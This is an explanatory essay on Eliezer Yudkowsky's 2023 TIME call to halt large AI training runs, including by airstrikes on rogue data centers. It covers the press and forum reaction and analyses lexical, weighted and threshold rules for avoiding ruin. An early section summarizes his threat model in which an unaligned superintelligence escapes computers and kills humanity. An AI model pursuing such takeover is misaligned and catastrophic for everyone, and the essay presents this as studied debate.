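# Drastic measures to avert AI ruin and the 2023 dispute over airstrikes on data centers

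## What the 2023 essay proposed and how it was received

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has worked since 2001 on making very capable AI systems safe. On 29 March 2023, TIME published his essay "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called on governments to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems everywhere and indefinitely, and to be willing to destroy by airstrike a data center that a country built in defiance of the ban. He also wrote that preventing extinction by AI should rank above preventing a nuclear war. Some readers took this as a frank account of what a serious ban would require. Critics took it as proof that people who put avoiding AI catastrophe above everything else will end up defending worldwide surveillance, coercing states and preventive war, meaning force used against a danger that may arise later.

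Yudkowsky is a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Many people regard him as one of the field's founders, according to Slashdot's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down*, a summary from the day the essay came out. He wants to close the AI industry, yet Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had credited him earlier that year with doing more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), the trade publication DatacenterDynamics recalled. AGI is AI that matches or surpasses humans in every area. Altman thought Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Yudkowsky told a podcast that he had cried all night over OpenAI's founding.

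### The pause letter and the case for extinction by default

A system such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the essay, is a neural network, a huge array of numbers that computers adjust little by little until the network produces the outputs its makers want. The whole process of adjustment is called a training run. The largest runs need thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many simple calculations at once) working together in a GPU cluster. Engineers measure the size of a run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the computers perform.

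The essay was a reply to an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, who included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Yudkowsky did not sign, writing that he respected those who had and that six months would be better than nothing, but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve" the problem.

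His reasons concern superintelligence, AI that is much better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Developers cannot determine a system's aims by inspecting what he called "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". He thought such a system could in principle be made to care about human beings, but nobody yet knows how. A superintelligence without that care would have uses for the matter people are made of, even if it hated no one, and people could not stop it. He compared the contest to a ten-year-old playing the best chess program, or an 11th-century army fighting a 21st-century one. The superintelligence would also not stay inside computers for long, since laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences.

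The last step in Yudkowsky's argument is that making superintelligence safe will take time and has to succeed on the first serious attempt. Engineers in other fields learn from their disasters, but this disaster would leave nobody to learn. Researchers took more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky guessed that the safety work could easily take half that long, some thirty years. He wrote that OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do the alignment work "ought to be enough to get any sensible person to panic", and that DeepMind had no plan at all.

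He claimed that under anything like present conditions the death of everyone on Earth was "the obvious thing that would happen", though he did not claim that survival was impossible in principle. As is usual in an opinion column, he stated most of the steps towards that conclusion without defending them at length. The word "obvious" matters because the measures he went on to propose look very different to a reader who puts the danger at 99 percent than to one who puts it at 5 percent.

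Many researchers, he wrote, privately expect a catastrophe but carry on because others would continue without them. He called this a collective action problem, and he turned to governments because he thought the rest of humanity ought to step in and solve it.

### The policy passage

Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban that would bind governments and armed forces as well as companies. "There can be no exceptions", he wrote. If the United States began the policy, China would have to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage, and an exemption for the Pentagon would show that they were. He considered one exception, for systems trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the point where they start to talk or plan. He said he would drop that exception if it complicated matters.

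Yudkowsky next called for shutting down "all the large GPU clusters" and all the large training runs. Read literally, the first demand is broader, because companies also use large clusters to run finished models for their customers. But he described the clusters as the places where the most powerful AIs "are refined", so he may have had only training in mind. He gave no figure for "large".

Governments would also cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and would lower the cap over time "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability every year. Under a fixed cap, a developer could after ten years train a system that would once have required about a thousand times the permitted computing power. To keep ability at the same level, regulators would have to halve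 the cap every year too, reducing it to about a thousandth of its starting value over those ten years. The rule would at first affect a few enormous sites, but would eventually cover a great many smaller ones.

To prevent evasion, he called for "immediate multinational agreements" to keep forbidden work from moving abroad, and for countries to "track all GPUs sold". He again set no threshold, so the tracking would include GPUs bought for video games.

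The next sentence made the essay notorious. If intelligence shows that "a country outside the agreement" is building a GPU cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Building the cluster would be enough to trigger a strike on a state that had not joined the treaty, even if nobody had started a training run. The evidence would come from the attacking countries' own intelligence services.

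Yudkowsky also wrote that nobody should frame the policy as a contest of national interests. He wanted governments to make it explicit in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers will "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. These claims differ in strength. One can think extinction worse than nuclear war, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and still refuse to accept any given chance of nuclear war to make extinction a little less likely. "Some risk" does indicate how much risk to accept, though only vaguely. Neither phrase quite commits him to lexical priority, a ranking in which any reduction in the chance of one outcome outweighs any amount of other goods.

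### Headlines, laughter and the forums

Early reports mostly got the proposal right. DatacenterDynamics reported that Yudkowsky thought "we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centers", and quoted the airstrike sentence in full, with the lines around it. Business Insider and Slashdot led with "shut it all down".

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is the clearest case of misreporting. Vice opened by reporting that Yudkowsky wanted countries to use the threat of nuclear war, and to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not give up the research. He wrote neither. Vice also described his limit on computing power as a limit on "power draw", which is electricity. A few paragraphs later, it quoted the airstrike and nuclear sentences word for word, so an attentive reader could have caught the mistake. The headline is harder to fault because, as a ranking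 of outcomes, it is close to what he wrote.

Vice also raised a serious objection that does not depend on the misquotation. It argued that the most likely parties to such a strike are the United States and China, and that a raid by either on the other's soil "would start a war, full stop". The Pentagon had just shot down a Chinese balloon, and Vice asked how it would respond to bombs on a data center in San Antonio. Vice also argued that nuclear weapons exist and their effects have been studied, whereas the danger Yudkowsky feared was a conjecture. He would presumably answer that waiting for evidence of the same quality about superintelligence means waiting until it is too late.

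On 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the pause letter. The airstrikes did not come up, but Doocy did raise extinction. According to the transcript kept by The American Presidency Project, he cited an expert from MIRI who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she would agree that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed, and Doocy said, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" In her replies, Jean-Pierre thanked him for the drama, referred several times to "a comprehensive process", and mentioned the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of October 2022.

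Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* connected the quotation with Yudkowsky's essay. Fox also asked the National Security Council to comment on the proposed moratorium, but had received no comment after more than 24 hours. Other outlets covered the laughter. Asher (2023) reported it for The Independent in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, and Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* treated it as comedy about a robot apocalypse. VentureBeat reported that President Biden told his science advisers the following Tuesday that AI could help with disease and climate change but also carried possible risks to society, the economy and national security.

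People who shared much of Yudkowsky's worry read the essay most closely. jacquesthibs (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, posted extracts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The movement was still recovering from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of its main donors. One commenter said that when a prominent member asks governments to commit in advance to strikes, even on nuclear powers, it is time to heed the warnings against naive utilitarianism, the habit of doing wild things because a quick expected-value calculation favors them. Another looked forward to seeing the movement's leaders condemn Yudkowsky "for calling for state-sponsored terrorism in a national magazine".

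That last charge, of terrorism, came without an argument and fits badly. Terrorism ordinarily means violence meant to frighten a population, usually carried out in secret and against civilians. Yudkowsky had described an announced policy of a group of governments, with a building as the target. Such a strike might still be illegal or have monstrous consequences. Another commenter, Perkins, accused him of "calling for literal nuclear strikes and great power war" and predicted that talk of this kind would lead to terrorist attacks on GPU clusters and on people who work in AI. The accusation is wrong about the essay, but the prediction is about how other people would interpret it, so quoting the essay correctly does not answer it.

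A more productive exchange concerned countries that never sign. A defender of the essay had described the proposal as an international treaty with teeth. A critic replied that attacking states outside a treaty does not enforce it, and that "teeth" was a euphemism for war. The defenders pointed to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that if a country stayed out of it and openly built such weapons, nobody should be surprised if its members eventually acted, perhaps by force. They also expected many steps before any bombing, starting with diplomacy and then sanctions, and thought that small states would give in early. This is a sensible way to run such a policy, but the defenders added these steps themselves, as Yudkowsky's passage goes directly from the intelligence report to the airstrike.

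Much of the remaining disagreement was about probability. One commenter granted that the plan made sense for somebody who thinks doom is more than 99 percent likely, but called it "absolutely insane" for anybody who, like the commenter, puts the figure below 20 percent. Another answered that a 15 percent chance of extinction should already make people far more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war. An AI developer disputed the idea that colleagues expect to kill everyone and go to work anyway. Somebody else tried the essay on four friends from outside the field. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill people, but was willing to defer to experts and slow down drastically. Another also wanted safeguards, but thought the piece was overwrought and its argument was missing several steps. Four friends are a small sample, but their reactions suggest that the essay's case for caution was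 more persuasive than its certainty about doom.

### What Yudkowsky said he meant

Yudkowsky replied on Twitter within two days, and reposted copies of the TIME essay now include the replies as addenda. On 30 March he answered the accusation that he had called for violence. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. He said he had stated this openly so that honest opponents could argue that the harm was too great. He distinguished lawful force from violence, and he has kept to that distinction. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, from April 2026, he described the force behind a treaty as "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

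In an addendum of 31 March, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign, and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first "continues to make sense to me". He meant that the allies should carry out a conventional strike even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation, which was the nuclear risk the essay referred to.

He gave a reason for saying so in advance. Suppose that Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large GPU cluster could kill everyone, and Russia starts to build one. If Russia thinks the others will back down when threatened with nuclear weapons, but they have decided to strike regardless, the result is a war that neither side expected. In his view, both world wars began with unclear commitments of this sort. He added that the allies should be clear even if they are mistaken about the danger,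 because avoiding an accidental war depends on Russia knowing what they believe and what they will do. This is ordinary deterrence reasoning. It supports being clear about a commitment, but it doesn't settle whether to make one, since an alliance that states its intentions clearly may still be wrong about the danger and start a nuclear war over a harmless cluster.

He conceded that most international agreements bind only the states that join them, and that an alliance which declares its intent to strike outsiders is "extraordinary", though he claimed Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He thought a plan that needed every country's signature could not work at all, whereas a coalition of nuclear powers could, at least in theory, go ahead without Russia. He did not expect any of this to happen, and wrote, "I expect that we all die".

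The nuclear version continued to circulate despite the corrections. On 6 June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words in defense of AI, as Guzman (2023) reported that day in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*. In the text on the firm's site, a16z, he wrote of "true believers in killer AI" who demanded measures from a ban "all the way up to military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". Further on he listed "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" among the events that this "cult" looked to for salvation. He named nobody in the passage, but the mention of airstrikes suggests that he meant the TIME essay. If so, he attributed to its author a policy that the author had publicly rejected more than two months earlier.

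Andreessen also argued against the premise. He said that AI is mathematics and code, has never been alive, and so can no more have goals than a toaster can. Yudkowsky had already answered this in the essay, where he argued that the danger depends on whether a machine searches powerfully for outputs that satisfy some complicated criterion, not on whether it is conscious. A chess program, for example, can win games without being alive. Andreessen made a better argument when he asked what the testable hypothesis was and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. Yudkowsky had conceded half of this when he wrote that nobody can calculate the thresholds in advance and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing. He thinks this ignorance is a reason to stop, whereas Andreessen sees it as grounds for not believing the warning.

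### Which readings the wording supports

Yudkowsky asked governments to agree on a worldwide ban and then to be willing to strike a data center that broke it. He did not propose attacking any site that existed in 2023, or any attack by private persons. The claim that he wants to nuke data centers is false, and the claim that he wants to bomb them leaves out these conditions.

He was less persuasive about how the false version arose. He wrote that the meaning would be clear from any plain reading to people who had not "been previously lied-to" about it. But one of the essay's defenders on the forum had told Perkins that Yudkowsky wanted a policy backed by whatever force it required, "plausibly including nuclear", and withdrew that phrase only after the clarification appeared. A LessWrong user who reposted the clarification also doubted that people needed any prompting to misread the essay.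 The wording helps explain the misreading, since an "exchange" has two sides and the essay does not say which fires first. When Yudkowsky restated the sentence on 31 March, he added in square brackets that the other country would initiate the exchange, a detail missing from the magazine version.

Other alarming readings of the essay are accurate. It supports attacking a state that never joined the agreement, and attacking a half-built site based on intelligence that may be wrong. It does not exempt nuclear powers. The addendum confirms that nuclear powers are not exempt, and in one respect it goes further than the essay, which mentioned "some risk" of a nuclear exchange. In the Russian example, Yudkowsky wrote that allies who believed in the danger would not think it in their interest to let the cluster go ahead even if it were "a true and certain fact" that Russia would respond with nuclear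 weapons.

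## What it means to rank ruin below every other outcome

Most people would agree with Yudkowsky that extinction is the worst outcome. But governments usually choose between policies that make extinction slightly more or less likely and have other drawbacks, and people who agree on the ranking can still disagree sharply about those choices.

Ruin is an outcome from which there is no recovery, in this case human extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. Probability theorists call such a state absorbing, because a process can enter it but has zero chance of leaving. A gambler can recover from losing nine tenths of a fortune but not from losing all of it, because there is nothing left to bet. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the extinction of a species as the biological equivalent, and argue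 that public policy should treat ruin differently from every other kind of harm.

Taleb and colleagues base their argument partly on repetition. Somebody who takes a single one-in-10,000 risk of ruin will almost certainly survive it. The chance of surviving n such risks is 0.9999 to the power n, so the chance of ruin is about 63 percent after 10,000 of them and about 99 percent after 46,000. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. That is a stronger conclusion than the mathematics supports, because ruin becomes certain only if the risks keep coming and do not shrink fast enough. A civilization that faced a 10 percent risk this century and halved it in every later century would have about an 81 percent chance of never meeting ruin. The same arithmetic applies to nuclear threats. If each confrontation over a data center carries a small chance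 of a war that nobody survives, an alliance's total risk of ruin grows with the number of confrontations it goes through.

### Three rules and one choice

Each policy X that a government could choose has a probability of ruin, p(X), and an expected value for everything else it brings about, v(X). Lexical priority for avoiding ruin means that X is better than Y whenever p(X) is smaller than p(Y), whatever v(X) and v(Y) are. If the two probabilities are exactly equal, the policy with the higher v is better. The name comes from the political philosopher John Rawls and refers to dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters match.

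A weighted rule assigns ruin a very large but finite penalty W and scores a policy X as v(X) − p(X) × W. A larger W justifies larger sacrifices to reduce the risk of ruin, but a large enough loss elsewhere can always outweigh a given reduction in that risk.

A threshold rule gives avoiding ruin lexical priority only when the probability of ruin is above some set level t. Below t, ordinary cost-benefit analysis applies. The probability compared with t can be the total risk that remains under a policy or the amount by which the policy changes the risk, and the two versions may give different results.

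Suppose a government has two options. Option A leaves the risk of extinction at 10 percent. Option B lowers it to 9.999 percent through a war that kills a billion people. The difference in risk is one chance in 100,000.

The lexical rule requires choosing B. It would still do so if the war killed seven billion people, as long as the total risk of extinction, including through the war, was still 9.999 percent. Those deaths would affect the choice only if the options carried the same risk of extinction, and they don't.

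The weighted rule gives a different answer if W is the 8.2 billion people now alive. One chance in 100,000 of saving them saves 82,000 expected lives, while the war kills a billion people. Each victim of the war already had a 10 percent chance of dying in the catastrophe, so the expected net loss from the war is about 900 million lives. That is still more than 10,000 times the gain, so A is better under this rule.

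With a threshold, the answer depends on the value of t and what it applies to. If t is a total risk of 1 percent, both options leave the risk above it, so the risk of ruin decides the ranking and B ranks higher. If t is a total risk of 20 percent, both options leave the risk below it and A ranks higher. A also ranks higher if t applies to the difference in risk between the options and is, for example, a tenth of a percentage point. A threshold on total risk therefore doesn't rule out drastic measures for anyone who thinks the risk is already well above it.

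### Counting the people who might live later

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. If a billion people live on Earth at any time, for a hundred years each, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, then 10^16 people are still to come. With that figure as W, one chance in 100,000 is worth 10^11 expected lives, or 100 billion. The war would still kill one billion, so the weighted rule now favors B by a hundred to one. The rule switches from A to B when W passes 10^14, or 100 trillion people.

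So a person can choose option B without giving anything absolute priority. Critics who fear where avoiding ruin may lead therefore need to do more than refute the lexical rule, because defenders who reject the rule may still accept the war. The choice depends largely on whether possible future people should count. Someone who thinks that people who never exist have lost nothing will leave them out and stay with A.

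The case for B is also less secure than the hundred-to-one ratio makes it look. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper about what people who care about the far future should work on, gives a similar example. Governments can remove a 1 percent risk that terrorists will kill everyone with engineered diseases, but only by forming a strong world government that makes civilization 5 percent less valuable at every later time. If the best available future is worth 100, the expected value is 95 with the world government and 99 without it. Someone who considers only the risk of catastrophe would still choose the world government, despite its lower expected value.

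The war in option B raises the chance of survival from 90 to 90.001 percent, an improvement of about one part in 90,000. If the war also made the surviving world permanently worse by more than that proportion, A would be better no matter how many future people one counted. A war that kills a billion people could easily do that much damage to institutions and to the habits that keep peace. A defender of B can reply that the damage would heal. Even if the world were worth nothing for 10,000 years and then recovered completely, the loss would be one part in 100,000 of a billion years, and B would narrowly win. The choice then depends on whether the harm lasts. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become permanently fixed during this century. If that is right, lasting harm from such a war is more likely. For someone who uses the lexical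 rule, whether the harm lasts is irrelevant unless it amounts to ruin.

One can also doubt that value grows in proportion to the number of people. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives on an unspoiled Earth. By common sense, a 0.1 percent chance of a better future could not be worth a 99.9 percent risk of extinction, however good that future was. One explanation is that value has a ceiling. If the whole future can never be worth more than, say, ten trillion present lives, then further centuries and planets stop adding to W, and the weighted rule goes back to A. Such a ceiling is a standard answer to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of enormous value determine every decision. But someone has to choose the ceiling, and a quadrillion lives would be too high to rule out the war.

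### Infinite cost is a different claim

Taleb and colleagues do not estimate W. They measure harm by adding up the destruction at each moment for as long as it lasts. Because ruin lasts forever, they treat its harm as infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite gain can balance. They add that in such a case "we must do everything we can to avoid the catastrophe".

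The premise that losing the future is an infinite loss holds only if the future would have been infinite, and the 10^16 people in the earlier calculation are a finite number. Taleb and colleagues also describe potential gains as "necessarily finite", but by their own measure a benefit that lasted forever would be infinite.

Even if we grant the premise, treating ruin as infinitely bad does not produce a lexical ranking. Ten percent of infinity and 9.999 percent of infinity are both infinite, so A and B tie. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith illustrates the problem with the example of a doctor who has three drugs for an otherwise fatal disease. The first has a 20 percent chance of killing the patient, the second a 1 percent chance, and the third a chance of 0.00000001. The third is obviously best. But if death is infinitely bad, all three drugs are equally bad,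 and the doctor may use any of them.

Smith avoids multiplying by infinity by giving each outcome a pair of numbers and comparing the second numbers only if the first are equal. Option A becomes (−0.1, 0), where −0.1 stands for the 10 percent risk of ruin and 0 for the absence of war deaths. Option B becomes (−0.09999, −1 billion). B ranks above A because −0.09999 is higher than −0.1. This puts the lexical rule in proper mathematical form and shows that it is at least coherent.

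Taleb and colleagues would probably not choose the war. Their paper rejects the idea that a threat of ruin justifies every preventive measure. They write that people often mistake a local harm for ruin and overreact, like a patient who has dangerous surgery to remove a benign growth. Even where the threat is real, they write, intervening may create new dangers of the same size. They prefer to remove the activity that causes the danger. Closing down large training runs would fit that advice fairly well, whereas a war would add something new to a system that nobody fully understands. They would have good reason to doubt that anyone could know whether a war killing a billion people would lower the total risk to 9.999 percent or raise it to 11.

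### Lexical rules when nobody is certain

Lexical rules are much older than worries about AI. Kant held that one must keep a promise whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that one must never knowingly punish an innocent person. Philosophers often discuss such rules using cases with known outcomes, and the rules are hard to extend to an act with only a tiny chance of killing someone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) argues that there are only three ways to extend them and that all three fail.

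One way to rank ruin below every other outcome is to forbid any act that risks it. Applied to moral rules, this standard would forbid almost everything, because almost every act has some chance of breaking almost any rule. For example, any act might break a promise the person has forgotten, so Kant's rule against breaking promises would forbid every act.

Two options never carry exactly the same risk of ruin. A new hospital, a change in school hours or a trade agreement each makes extinction very slightly more or less likely, and the lexical rule would decide on that difference alone. A health minister would have to choose between hospitals by their effect on the survival of the species, without weighing the benefit to patients.

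If the rule instead applied only to certainties, it would be useless, because no policy makes ruin certain or rules it out.

The remaining option is to apply the ranking only when the probability is above a threshold. Huemer objects with the example of a donor who has $20,000 and believes that a great work of art is worth more than any quantity of lesser goods. Two artists each need $10,000 to go on working, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. Each grant is therefore wrong on its own, because the money would do more good among the poor. But the chance that at least one of the two artists produces a masterpiece is above the threshold, so the donor must make both grants, even though each is wrong when considered separately.

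The same thing happens with ruin if the threshold applies to the difference a policy makes. A government might consider 10,000 safety measures, each of which would take a thousandth of a percentage point off a 10 percent risk. Each reduction is too small to reach the threshold, so the government weighs the measure in the ordinary way and may reject it as too expensive. But together the measures would remove the risk, so the government would have to adopt them at any price. Its obligation therefore depends on whether officials present the measures one at a time or in a single bill.

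Frank Jackson and Michael Smith had already used an argument of this kind against absolute prohibitions in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Tarsney retells their main case in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. The marksman's moral code requires killing deliberate attackers to save their victims, but absolutely forbids killing someone who threatens others by accident. Suppose the code tolerates up to a 10 percent chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier has an independent 9 percent chance of being innocent. Each shot is then acceptable, but the chance of killing at least one innocent person over both shots is about 17 percent, which the code forbids. The code would seem to let the marksman kill the skiers with two separate bullets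 but not with a single bullet that hits both, even though the same people would die either way.

This is a problem for some of Yudkowsky's critics too. Anyone who believes that a state must never kill innocent people in a preventive war, whatever the benefit, has to say how small a chance of killing them is acceptable, and whether that limit applies to each raid or to the whole campaign.

An obvious reply is to apply the limit to all the risks combined. Huemer objects that even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted level, over millions of trials they would still almost certainly punish somebody innocent. If all trials share one limit, the standard of proof a jury must use depends on how many people other juries have already convicted. That is absurd for juries but much less so for extinction, because everybody shares the same world and can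 lose it only once. A common limit on the total risk, where the risk one laboratory takes leaves less for the others, is therefore at least intelligible. But it has the same problem as in the choice between A and B, because it requires the war whenever the total risk is above the limit.

It is also unclear where a threshold should be, or why a 27 percent chance of breaking a promise should be acceptable and a 28 percent chance forbidden. Tarsney derives a figure from the principle that one should never choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness, and more likely to reach some. In simple cases this forbids an act once the chance that it breaks an absolute rule reaches 50 percent. But Tarsney admits that a judge should not be content with a 49 percent chance of punishing an innocent person, and it would be even stranger to tolerate that chance of extinction.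 Stricter principles could lower the threshold for graver wrongs. As Tarsney also says, though, adjusting for both the probability and the gravity of a wrong pushes one towards weighing them against each other, which the lexical rule was supposed to avoid.

In the skier case, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately, and counting the single bullet as two choices because the marksman could have spared either skier. If the only possible shot hits both, firing it is one choice, which the code forbids. Whether the marksman may kill both with one bullet therefore depends on whether separate shots were also possible, which Tarsney calls extremely counterintuitive.

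Some philosophers think that lexical rules can survive these problems. Chad Lee-Stronach, in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), argues that they can give satisfactory guidance, and Martin Smith builds on his proposal to leave out of the calculation any risk below a very low threshold. Ignoring such risks explains why people may drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, although the drive might kill somebody. But Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously harms rational decision-making. One difficulty is how to divide up the possibilities. A 10 percent risk of extinction might consist of a billion different sequences of events, each too unlikely to count, and a careless analyst could then ignore the whole risk. In any case, the proposal doesn't help with A and B, because a 10 percent risk is not negligible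 and the rule therefore still favors the war.

Huemer's own solution is the weighted rule. If certain ruin gives a reason of weight W against a policy, a probability p of ruin gives a reason of weight p × W. The 10,000 small safety measures then have the same total value whether they are considered one at a time or as a single bill, and nobody has to choose a threshold. But the rule requires W to be a number, and the disagreement about future people becomes a disagreement about how large W is.

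### Who holds the lexical view

The best-known rule that looks lexical is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Maxipok, under which people pursuing the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" for extinction and also for any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends, so the term is somewhat broader than ruin as defined here. Read literally, Maxipok favors option B, because B has the higher probability of an OK outcome and that probability is the rule's only criterion.

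Bostrom offered this ranking as a rule of thumb. He argued that for utilitarians who count all future people equally and are neutral about risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", because so much value is at stake. The rule is a shortcut for weighing outcomes by their value and probability, so one should drop it where the full calculation gives a different answer.

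MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, argue that the two often differ. Maxipok works if nearly all possible futures are either very good or almost worthless, because then only the chance of a very good one is worth changing. If the value of possible futures varies continuously, Maxipok ignores everything that would make a surviving civilization better or worse, as in the world government example. Bostrom himself had written that the concept of existential risk is less useful when many intermediate futures are about equally plausible. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports that the picture of two sharply separate groups is common among people who defend Maxipok. They may act as if they held the lexical view, but they are relying on a belief about what the future could be like, and evidence could change that belief.

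Taleb and colleagues come closest to the lexical view in their wording, with a table that sums up the precautionary approach to ruin as "avoid at all costs". But they also warn against intervention, so they would be unlikely to support a war to prevent ruin. Anyone who held the lexical view consistently would have to accept option B at the stated figures, and still accept it if the reduction in risk shrank to a billionth of a percentage point. It is hard to name anyone who has defended that in public.

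### Testing the essay

Yudkowsky ranked preventing AI extinction above preventing nuclear war, and Vice took this to mean that in his moral calculus he was willing to kill potentially billions of people to prevent something he fears. Even if Vice is right, Yudkowsky's ranking is not necessarily lexical. Someone who expects all 8.2 billion people to die unless training stops would also accept enormous losses under the weighted rule, without counting future people.

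Yudkowsky thinks an effective ban would reduce the chance of extinction from nearly 100 percent to something much lower. The lexical, weighted and threshold rules all recommend the ban when the reduction is that large, so his recommendation does not show which one he is using. The rules can be told apart only by what they recommend for small reductions in risk, which the essay does not discuss.

Some of Yudkowsky's other remarks suggest that he did not hold a lexical ranking, under which no medical benefit could justify even a slight additional chance of ruin. He was tempted to exempt biology systems from the ban, though he can hardly have thought that this added exactly zero risk. He also kept the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. A lexical ranking would require breaking it as soon as a nuclear strike seemed slightly more likely than a conventional one to stop a dangerous cluster, unless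 breaking the taboo would itself make ruin more likely. He also asked nuclear powers to run "some risk" of an exchange, but a lexical ranking would give them no reason to limit that risk unless the exchange itself could cause ruin.

The best evidence on the other side is a tweet that he later deleted because he worried that some people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike. When somebody asked him how many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors to form a viable population, with room to spare and a sustainable food supply, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". The only limit in his answer is the point at which humanity could no longer recover, which is also the limit a lexical rule would set. But he expects AGI to kill everyone. For somebody that certain, any number of survivors is better than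 none, so the weighted rule gives the same answer.

On balance, he seems to be weighing finite losses while almost sure of extinction. If so, evidence that the danger is smaller should make him less willing to risk a war. How much less depends on how much weight he gives to humanity reaching the stars, which his answer mentions. Someone who counts everyone who might one day live there can think extinction is far from certain and still choose option B.

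## The objection that ruin avoidance justifies too much

The TIME essay revived an older complaint about people who put avoiding ruin first, which is that if nothing matters as much as survival, no way of securing it is off limits. Critics usually offer this as a warning, but one can also write it out as an argument:

1. The rule is to do whatever lowers the chance of ruin.
2. Worldwide surveillance, coercing states or going to war would lower it.
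3. So the rule requires these measures.
4. They are plainly wrong.
5. So the rule is false.

A correct rule can't require something wrong, so the conclusion follows if the earlier steps hold. But step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 alone, because the lexical rule requires a war only when no other policy, such as treaty inspections, would leave the risk as low. The critic therefore has to describe a situation in which a drastic measure lowers the risk more than anything milder would. The situation can be imaginary, because the rule is supposed to hold in every case, real or imaginary.

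### The lunatic in Germany

The Swedish scholar Olle Häggström described a hypothetical case in his book *Here Be Dragons*, which Émile Torres quotes in the 2023 Truthdig essay *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*. The CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to wipe out humanity. Nobody knows who or where the lunatic is. Häggström wrote that a president who took Nick Bostrom's arithmetic to heart might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

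*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) starts from the same 10^16 future people as the calculation above and concludes that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth a hundred times more, or ten billion lives, which far exceeds Germany's population of about 84 million. If we count only the 8.2 billion people now alive, removing the risk is worth 8,200 lives and the attack is monstrous. So the example is a problem for the weighted rule as well as the lexical one, provided that future people count in full.

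Torres, a philosopher, spent about a decade promoting longtermism before turning against it. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) describes longtermism as the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres mostly accuses longtermists of neglecting climate change and poverty, which they treat as minor beside the trillions of people who might live later. The essay also claims that the ideology contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe", but its remark that believers may use "extraordinary means" refers to how they treat critics of their movement, not to war. Torres made extreme measures central to the argument in the Truthdig essay, which presents Yudkowsky's proposal as the earlier fear come true.

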